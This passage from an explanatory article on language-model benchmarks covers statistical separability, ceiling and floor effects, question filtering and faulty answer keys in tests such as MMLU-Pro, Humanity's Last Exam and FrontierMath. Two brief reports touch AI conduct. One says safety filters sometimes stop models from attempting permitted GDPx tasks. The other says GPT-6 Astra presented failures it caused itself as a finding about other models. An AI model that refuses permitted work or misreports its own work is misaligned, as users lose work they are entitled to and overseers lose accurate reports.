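| Random selection | 55.2% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 44.9% |
| Clustering by meaning | 60.3% | 55.2% | 77.9% | 55.2% |
| EffiEval | 83.8% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Items common to five EffiEval runs | 60.5% | 79.6% | 5.9% | 44.5% |

EffiEval's advantage probably comes largely from choosing many of the same items in each run. If a method always chose the same 100 items, each model's score would stay the same from run to run, apart from randomness in its answers. The ranges would shrink to zero, so even a one-question lead would count as separation, however badly the items were chosen. On HellaSwag, where EffiEval's choices varied about as much as those from clustering, clustering separated more pairs of models.

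Agreement with rankings from the full benchmarks is better evidence. With 100 items, Kendall's tau was 0.96 on GSM8K, compared with 0.87 for random selection. The improvement was smaller on MMLU (0.89 against 0.86) and less than 0.02 on the other two benchmarks.

A set of questions can also cover many skills but be poor at telling models apart if some of the questions are too easy. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama to choose 2,082 MMLU items, tau was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for random selection. They attribute the lower tau to some of the chosen questions being too easy.

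### The argument for measuring one thing

Another disadvantage of a mixed benchmark is that its ranking depends on the mix. If the programming and law benchmark had 600 programming questions and 400 law questions, model P would lead by 82% to 78%, which is statistically significant because the gap is more than two standard errors. With the proportions reversed, model Q would have an equally significant lead, even though the models' skills would be the same. On a benchmark of only programming questions, P would lead whatever the number of questions, and more questions would make the lead clearer.

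Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this trade-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They defined diversity as the disagreement between the rankings from a benchmark's separate tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure instability, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which moves every model's expected score on the task towards the level of guessing. The order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the overall average. They searched for the combination of changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

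More diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and instability. On GLUE, an older set of language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, the worst combination reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst combination reversed 54%.

These are worst cases, found by a search that could make almost all of a task's answers random. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the worst combination reversed 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Part of the trade-off follows from arithmetic, because a model that beats another on every task stays ahead under any weighting of the tasks, so only pairs with different strengths can switch places. Chance probably also contributes to the leaderboard's diversity figure, because Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models, some of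 which may have been too close for single tasks to rank reliably.

Leaderboards that combine ranks or win rates instead of scores can also be unstable, because adding one model can reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus below GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

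Rankings by average score don't have this problem, since adding a third model doesn't change the scores of the first two. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that majority voting between metrics can give a consistent ranking. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's scores fall in both directions from its highest-scoring model. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined, 1,426 met this condition in all 57 subjects.

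The top of a ranking can be stable even on a varied benchmark. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) studied models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or group them. Nine English datasets for grouping texts fell into four sets with closely correlated results, and one set contained five of the nine. When the researchers ranked the models again with one dataset from each set, the top three stayed near the top, as one would expect if their advantage was broad.

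### The attenuation paradox

Making a test measure only one thing can leave it less able to separate test-takers. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) describes how test theorists noticed this problem in the 1940s. They wanted reliable tests, meaning that two equivalent versions would give similar scores. The standard advice was to use closely related items of about equal difficulty, each solved by roughly half the test-takers. But Ledyard Tucker pointed out in 1946 that if such items were perfectly reliable, anyone who solved one would solve them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

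If four models have abilities of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and every item on a test has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the expected scores are 12%, 27%, 73% and 88%. If the discrimination is 10, the scores are practically 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The second test is more consistent but can't separate the two best models. This is the attenuation paradox, in which making a test more reliable beyond some point makes it a worse measure of ability.

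Varying the difficulty of the items avoids the paradox, even if they all test the same skill. With the same discrimination of 10 and equal numbers of items at difficulties of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the four models would score about 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, accepted that the paradox exists but thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. Lord argued that a single overall measure of a test's quality mixes different things, and that the basic question is how well the test discriminates for a particular decision about a particular test-taker. By that standard, the concentrated benchmark from the first example is the better choice for comparing two models near an ability of 0, even though it would be poor for comparing models at 4.

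### Whether the difference is the right one

Representativeness is how closely a benchmark's items resemble the work or skill it stands for. It determines whether a difference between two models is the one that matters to the user, which is separate from whether the benchmark can detect a difference. If a user needs contracts drafted and the benchmark consists of exam questions, adding more exam questions will measure exam performance more precisely, not drafting skill.

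Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Hard, shows how a test could clearly separate models on something irrelevant. It consists of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 of them and "No" for 128. In the data from Luo and colleagues, BgGPT got every "Yes" puzzle right and every "No" puzzle wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The data don't include the models' answers, but this pattern would result if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

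On the real task, the two models score 48.8% and 51.2%, which correctly suggests that neither can solve the puzzles. If the task had 200 "Yes" puzzles and 50 "No" puzzles, the same behaviour would give BgGPT 80% and Hebrew-Gemma 20%. This 60-point gap would be about 17 standard errors, and it would appear again with new puzzles in the same proportions, but it would measure only which answer each model tends to give. Balancing the answers removes the gap and so makes the test a better measure of reasoning.

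Making a benchmark more representative can also help separate models. If 90% of a law firm's requests resemble the law questions in the earlier example and 10% resemble the programming questions, weighting the results accordingly gives model Q 88% and model P 72%. With 500 questions of each kind, Q leads by about seven standard errors, although the same answers produced a tie when both subjects counted equally.

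Real leaderboards can mislead users in the same way. When Sha and Zhao gave random weights to the six benchmarks on the open-model leaderboard, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model with the highest equal-weight average ranked only 441st of 4,576 on MATH. Someone who needs a model for mathematics would do better to look at the MATH score than the average.

A short benchmark can reproduce the ranking from a longer one without being representative. Wang, Ying and colleagues note that some datasets test the same abilities repeatedly. Choosing questions that cover each ability more evenly may change the ranking, and they suggest that preserving the original order may then be the wrong goal.

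## What happens when a test is made harder by removing easy questions

When the best models solve most of a benchmark, researchers often build a harder version of it. They usually run a panel of models on the questions, drop the ones the panel solves, add harder ones and check the answers. Scores then fall, and the gaps between models usually widen. But the filtering can put the panel's models at a disadvantage, it raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, and it can leave a test so hard that every model scores near zero.

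### MMLU-Pro

In the first half of 2024, most leading models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, made a harder version in four steps:

1. They ran eight small open models, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly.
2. They added problems from a science website and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench.
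3. They had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, so that most questions had ten options instead of four.
4. Experts checked the questions and answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped them find "wrong" options that might be right.

The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with an average of 9.5 options per question. A blind guess succeeds about 11% of the time, compared with 25% on MMLU. The extra options also created many faults for the experts to remove. In the questions from MMLU, the experts found 1,953 options marked wrong that were correct, as well as 350 wrong answers and 385 unsuitable questions.

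MMLU-Pro separated strong models much better than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro. That lead grew from about 2.5 standard errors to 15, even though MMLU-Pro has fewer questions.

Moving away from the ceiling explains only a small part of this. In log-odds, the gap between the two models grew from about 0.09 to 0.41. If it had stayed at 0.09, the lower scores would have widened the lead from 1 point to only about 2. The rest of the increase must come from what the new questions test, and the results by subject support this:

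| Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 55.0% | 35.9% | 19.1 points |
| Physics | 74.7% | 61.0% | 13.7 points |
| Mathematics | 76.1% | 62.8% | 13.3 points |
| History | 70.1% | 67.7% | 2.4 points |
| Psychology | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.9 points |
| Law | 51.0% | 51.2% | −0.2 points |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo tied on law, one of the hardest subjects. Engineering was about as hard for GPT-4o, but it led GPT-4-Turbo by 19 points there. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the problems they added from the science website, which require long derivations and calculations. GPT-4o was evidently much better than GPT-4-Turbo at such problems, and MMLU had contained few of them.

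MMLU-Pro didn't stay hard for long. When Wang and colleagues introduced it in June 2024, GPT-4o had the highest score of the models they tested, at 72.6%. By mid-2026, the top models scored about 91%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that tracks several benchmarks. With 12,032 questions, a lead of about 0.7 points is statistically significant at that accuracy, so the test may still separate some leading models. But its filter could only remove questions that eight small models from 2023 and early 2024 found easy, so a question that four of them missed stayed in the test, even though it may be trivial for every leading model today.

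### Removing questions that every model solves

CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists created it and modelled the problems on a junior researcher's first projects. Its makers' revised version, CritPt v2, has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that seven leading models solved 30 of these in all five attempts. The company dropped those 30 and now scores models on the other 40, which it calls the hard subset.

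In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the hard subset, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. The 11-point lead of GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 looks large, but with 40 questions it is only about one standard error:

SE of the difference = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 40 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 40) = 10.5 points

For an 11-point lead to be significant by this formula, the test would need about 140 questions. Artificial Analysis runs each question five times, which removes some of the noise. If a model's chances of solving the questions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in Miller's example, five runs would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 7 points. The lead would then be about 1.5 standard errors, which is still not significant.

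Dropping the 30 easy problems did almost nothing to help separate these two models. Suppose that both would have solved all 30:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lead | SE of the difference | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 problems | 84% | 78% | 6.3 points | 6.6 points | 0.95 |
| Hard subset of 40 | 72% | 61% | 11 points | 10.5 points | 1.05 |

The lead is 4.4 problems on both the full test and the subset. As a percentage, it is almost twice as large on the subset, which has 40 problems instead of 70, but the standard error grows nearly as much. Removing the easy problems makes the test cheaper to run. To gain more evidence about the top models, the test's makers would have to add problems that some of those models solve and others don't, since these have the most item information.

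Artificial Analysis also updated its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. It removed saturated questions, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Models then scored 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6 points, so replacing easy questions doesn't always make a test much harder.

### The disadvantage of being on the panel

Suppose two equally good models, F and N, each solve 600 of 1,000 questions. They solve the same 450, and each solves another 150 that the other misses. If researchers remove only the questions F solves, 400 remain. N solves 150 of these, or 37.5%, while F scores zero unless it solves some on a second try. The new benchmark therefore shows a large gap between two equally good models.

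The size of this bias depends on the rule for dropping questions. If the researchers used both models and dropped only the 450 questions that both had solved, each model would solve 150 of the remaining 550, and they would still tie. The CritPt hard subset uses a similar rule, so it should be nearly fair to the seven models on its panel. A weaker model outside the panel gains a little, because it might have failed some of the 30 dropped problems. MMLU-Pro's majority rule is less fair to its panel, but those eight models were so weak that this hardly affects comparisons between top models.

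*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter rule. Contributors could submit a question that required a written answer only if every model on the panel failed it. The panel included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. For multiple-choice questions, the rule made some allowance for lucky guesses.

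Early results show a possible sign of the bias. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), o1-mini, which was on the panel, scored 4.1%, while Llama 3.2 90B, which wasn't, scored 5.5%. The difference is 2.4 standard errors, and it favors Llama even though o1-mini was generally much better at mathematics and other reasoning. One pair picked from a long list of models is weak evidence, but the filter would produce a difference in this direction. Not every panel model ended up at the bottom, since o1 led the first results on the full set.

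The bias may also extend to models outside the panel. A developer's next model probably shares many of its predecessor's strengths and weaknesses, so a filter that removes the questions the predecessor does best on may also remove some that the new model does best on. This bias should matter less as models improve and begin to solve questions that no panel member could.

### Scores near zero

o1's leading score on the full Humanity's Last Exam was 8.0%. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", since the filter had removed the questions that models could answer. The scores weren't exactly zero because models can fail a question once and solve it the next time. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

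Guessing makes such scores even harder to interpret. In Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. If these had five options each, a model that guessed on all of them and failed everything else would score about 5%. Many models in early 2025 scored around that level or lower, so their ranking is weak evidence of which ones know more.

The floor effect mirrors the ceiling effect, so separating two models that score 0.6% and 1% takes about 4,000 questions, as many as separating 99% and 99.4%. But a large test can separate models whose scores are low but somewhat higher than this. In April 2025, the three best models on the text-only questions scored 18.6%, 14.0% and 11.1%. Because the test had more than 2,000 questions, the gap between each score and the next was at least 2.9 standard errors. Seven models that scored between 6.6% and 8.6% shared fourth place.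 On a test with 70 questions, the gap between 18.6% and 14.0% would have been only 0.7 standard errors.

The original version of CritPt was hard and had only 70 problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% on it, or about six problems. By the simple formula, any model that scored above about 2% would have been statistically tied with Gemini.

A floor effect tends to go away as models improve, whereas a ceiling effect gets worse. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, as the best score on the original CritPt. This is about half of GPT-6 Astra's score on the hard subset of CritPt v2, even though that subset leaves out the easiest problems. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because models can run code on v2 but not on the original, and the makers have revised the problems. These changes can evidently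 raise scores more than removing the easy problems lowers them.

### How a filter collects faulty questions

If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. The filter then treats the question as too hard for the model and keeps it.

Suppose that 3% of the answers in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and that strong models fail 5% of the sound questions. They fail about 49 of the 970 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. Of the 79 questions they fail, 38% are faulty. A researcher who kept only those 79 would turn a set with 3% faulty questions into one with 38%. Better panels make the problem worse:

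| Sound questions the panel fails | Faulty share of the questions it fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 76% |

The table assumes that models always fail faulty questions. In practice, a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, which lowers the figures a little. Filtering with a panel of weak models, as MMLU-Pro does, collects fewer faulty questions, but it also leaves in questions that strong models find easy.

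For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors made more than 70,000 submissions, and about 13,000 passed the filter. An honest mistake in the answer was enough to make an easy question look very hard. If 3% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of what the reviewers received. Contributors also had a financial reason to get questions past the filter, since the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

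Reviewers were supposed to catch these mistakes, but they didn't have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. When Phan and colleagues later had experts check the answers, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of them, and with 18% in a health-focused subset. The research company FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to a forum post titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse attributes this to the incentives used to build the test. The company also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

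More careful checking helps but doesn't guarantee that a test is free of errors. Epoch AI reports that CritPt problems received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, yet the benchmark's makers still had to revise the set.

### FrontierMath and the false ceiling

Faulty questions lower the highest achievable score below 100%. If 38% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, every model that solves all the sound questions would score about 62%, including a perfect one. Faulty questions also shrink the gaps between models that score below that maximum. A 10-point lead on the sound questions would be only about 6 points on the whole test.

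FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, so checking the answers takes a lot of work. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

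Epoch AI had previously believed that the error rate was much lower. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. It estimated that at least 30% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, subtracted 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard. With fatal errors in a third of the problems, that entire 30% could have been faulty. Researchers could not tell from scores alone whether models were failing because the mathematics was too hard or because the answer key was wrong.

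Correcting the errors should raise scores, since models now get credit for right answers that were previously marked wrong. If the errors affected all models equally, correcting them won't change the ranking. Epoch AI's changelog lists the corrections but not their effect on the ranking, but for Humanity's Last Exam, researchers have scored the same models before and after a correction.

### What happened when researchers repaired the questions

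For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and, as an extra check, had models solve each question eight times. They accepted 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 of the original questions gave valid results. The published scores imply that they changed the question or the answer in about 26% of the text-only items.

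One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences in computer hardware. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the theory would have been marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1.

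They then tested seven leading models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last column gives approximate scores on the questions that didn't change, calculated from the published figures:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
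| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

All seven models' scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The gap between first and last place narrowed only slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. The faults had therefore made every model look much weaker than it was.

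Repairing the many faulty questions didn't widen the gaps between models. The repaired questions were easier than the rest for most models, especially the weaker ones. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of them, compared with about 24% of the unchanged questions. Many may have been fairly easy questions that passed the filter only because their listed answers were wrong. Scores span about 24 points on the unchanged questions but only 9.4 points on the repaired ones.

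The repairs may be partly responsible. Models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but there is no sign that the repairs favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points, slightly less than average.

### Humanity's Last Exam in late 2026

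Humanity's Last Exam has gone from near the floor to near a probable false ceiling in less than two years. How well it separated the top models varied along the way:

| Date | Version | Leading scores | Separation at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full set | Best 8.0% | Little, because scores were near the guessing level |
| April 2025 | Text only | 18.6%, 14.0%, 11.1% | All three clearly separated |
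| February 2026 | Text only | 40.4%, 39.0%, 33.4% | First two tied, third clearly behind |
| Autumn 2026 | Full set | 54.8%, 46.5%, 46.4% | Leader clearly ahead, next five tied |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 68%, 64%, 60% | First and third separated, neighbours not quite |

On Scale Labs' autumn 2026 leaderboard, the leader is 8.3 points ahead, or 5.8 standard errors, while second and sixth place are only 2.2 points apart. The runners-up all scored around 45%, far from any ceiling. So a test can easily separate the best model from the others and still be of little use for choosing among the runners-up.

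In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. This isn't directly comparable with most earlier results. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, based on a single answer to each question. Tools such as web search can find facts that a model doesn't know. The makers had removed questions that a search could easily answer, but they identified those questions using search models from early 2025.

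A score of 74.2% may be close to the highest a model can legitimately get on the original questions. If about 26% of them are faulty and models match the faulty answers at most 20% of the time, as in the table above, the ceiling is between 74% and 79%. This estimate is rough because the 26% comes from the text-only questions and the 689 uncertain questions could contain more errors. If it is about right, comparisons between models at this level may soon depend on which model happens to match more of the faulty answers.

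In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released an update of HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that it keeps correcting in response to outside feedback. The benchmark's makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept in reserve. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a version researchers can switch to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. The 8-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is 3.7 standard errors. The 4-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. A gap of that size would be significant on a test of about 1,080 questions.

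HLE-Diamond's smaller size makes it less precise, but removing faulty questions makes up for most of the loss. If the two leading models took a 2,500-question version in which a quarter of the reference answers were wrong, and did as well on the sound questions as they did on HLE-Diamond, they would score 51% and 48%, a lead of 2.1 standard errors. A thousand sound questions therefore separate the models almost as well as the larger, flawed set, and cost less than half as much to run.

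The two halves of HLE-Diamond also give different results. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads 58% to 50% on the knowledge questions, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The knowledge half is harder, but as with law in MMLU-Pro, difficulty wouldn't have produced a gap unless the models also differed in what they know.

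## Why realistic tasks can separate models that tie on exam questions

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost level on GPQA Diamond but 42 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both benchmarks cover science, so the kind of task probably explains the difference. An exam question is short and comes with nearly everything a model needs to answer it. A realistic task may take dozens of steps, a single mistake can make it fail, and the model may have to work out what a good result would look like. These features can turn a small difference between models into a large one, or hide it if the task is so hard that both models fail.

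### Small differences multiply over many steps

Take the earlier example of two models that get 99% and 98% of steps right. If errors are independent and the models never repair them, the chance of finishing a task is

chance of finishing = p^k

where p is the chance of getting one step right and k is the number of steps. The last two columns show how many tasks a benchmark needs before the gap becomes statistically significant, and how many steps those tasks contain in total:

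| Steps per task | 99% model finishes | 98% model finishes | Gap | Tasks needed | Steps in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | about 1,130 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 points | about 120 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 60% | 36% | 24 points | about 31 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points | about 25 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.7 points | about 590 | 300,000 |

The gap is widest at about 69 steps, where one model finishes half the tasks and the other finishes a quarter. At 500 steps, both models fail almost every time, so the benchmark has a floor effect.

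Longer tasks let a much smaller benchmark separate the models, but they don't provide more information per step. Thirty-one 50-step tasks contain 1,550 steps, compared with 1,130 for separate one-step questions. The longer tasks need more steps because grading each one only as a pass or fail doesn't record how far the model got.

The formula is only an illustration, since real agents often notice and fix their mistakes. If both models fixed half of their mistakes, they would finish 78% and 60% of the 50-step tasks, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 17. But recovery can also separate models that tie on one-step questions. If two models both got 98% of steps right but only one fixed half of its mistakes, that model would finish 60% of the 50-step tasks and the other would finish 36%.

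Errors may also cluster. If most failures come from misreading the instructions at the start, a task with 50 steps may be hardly more difficult than one with 10.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects Claude Fable 5.2 to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is consistent with the idea that realistic tasks can separate models that otherwise tie, but it is one commentator's impression from use and doesn't distinguish length from difficulty.

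### One fault can fail the whole task

Strict marking has the same effect as extra steps. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and one model meets each of them 95% of the time and another 90%. With partial credit, the models score 95% and 90%. If a task counts only when a model meets all 20 requirements, they score 36% and 12%.

Strict marking produces a gap between these two models almost five times as wide as partial credit does, but it needs about 23 tasks to show a significant difference. Partial credit needs about 11, because it provides 20 results per task instead of one. This assumes that the requirements are independent. If a model tends to meet all of them or none, partial credit adds less. The argument for strict marking is that a client may have no use for a report that is 90% correct.

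Strict marking can push even the best models' scores close to zero. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the marking criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. That is about three of the 91 tasks. A model that fully solved none would be only 1.7 standard errors behind.

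According to Artificial Analysis, all 91 tasks come from four simulated projects, and tasks within a project share files and background. An error about one project may therefore lower a model's score on many of its tasks, so the 91 tasks probably provide much less evidence than 91 independent tasks would.

The Remote Labor Index shows how a floor effect can fade. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude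 Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is still too small to separate them.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that the benchmark's low scores are an advantage because they leave room to tell future models apart. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model at its launch in November 2026 scored 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%. By the simple standard-error formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is about 0.8 standard errors over Claude Fable 5.2 and 2.4 over Gemini 4 Carbon. Despite the room for higher scores, 206 tasks are too few to rank the top two models.

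Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking that uses partial grading to get more information from the very hard legal and financial tasks. It leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task. In the main ranking, such a refusal lowers the score just as a failed attempt does. A gap between two models' GDPx scores can therefore reflect their developers' safety policies as well as the models' skill.

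### Decisions that exam questions leave out

The writer of an exam question chooses the problem, states it clearly and makes sure it has one right answer. In most jobs, defining the problem is part of the work. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested models on 40 complete projects. Most recent models did well on structured tasks, but models varied considerably in how much of a whole project they could complete.

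Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran. Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An exam would be unlikely to reveal this mistake, because the exam's author would have set the limit.

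In this October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Lee also gives them similar overall scores, 166 and 164, on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. So the realistic tasks didn't separate these two models any better than the benchmarks did.

The next pair of models gave a different result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. If the gap is real, Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at something that Epoch AI's staff need and that ordinary benchmarks mostly miss. None of the six models in this November round met the standard for employees.

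How reliable the 17-point lead is depends on how many tasks produced it and how consistently people marked the work. The October averages covered five categories of task. If the November averages did too, and the categories are treated as a sample of Epoch AI's work, the lead is statistically significant only if it was fairly even across them, with a standard deviation below about 14 points. A lead of 42 points in two categories and a tie in the other three would also average about 17 points, but it would not be significant.

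Hand marking adds another source of error, but a strict marker barely affects the comparison if the same person marks both models' work on a task. The same two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, but the gap there could easily be due to chance, and the two tests represent different kinds of work.

### Real prompts are not enough

An older experiment gives better evidence on what realism contributes by itself. In 2024, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They started with 200,000 prompts, which a program sorted into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

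- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. From the rest they picked 250 topics at random and took two prompts from each. A language model acting as judge compared each model's replies to these 500 prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4.

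They calculated a 95% range for each model's score by resampling the judge's verdicts. Separability, the measure EffiEval borrowed, is the share of model pairs whose ranges don't overlap. This is a stricter test than ordinary statistical significance. If two models have equal standard errors, their scores must differ by at least 2.8 standard errors of the difference to count as separated, compared with the usual 1.96.

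Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, separated 166 of the 190 pairs among 20 models (87.4%). MT-Bench, an earlier test of chat replies with 160 prompts, separated 43 (22.6%). Part of the difference comes from size, since a test with 160 prompts has a standard error about 1.8 times as large as one with 500. But size can't explain all of it, because AlpacaEval has 800 prompts and separated slightly fewer pairs than Arena-Hard (83.2%).

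MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, close to Arena-Hard's 0.93. Its order was mostly right, but the uncertainty ranges around its scores were too wide to rank most pairs of models with confidence.

Li and colleagues then applied their method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones:

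| | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Rank correlation with the human ranking | 0.915 | 0.455 |
| Confident agreement with the human ranking | 88.6% | 36.4% |

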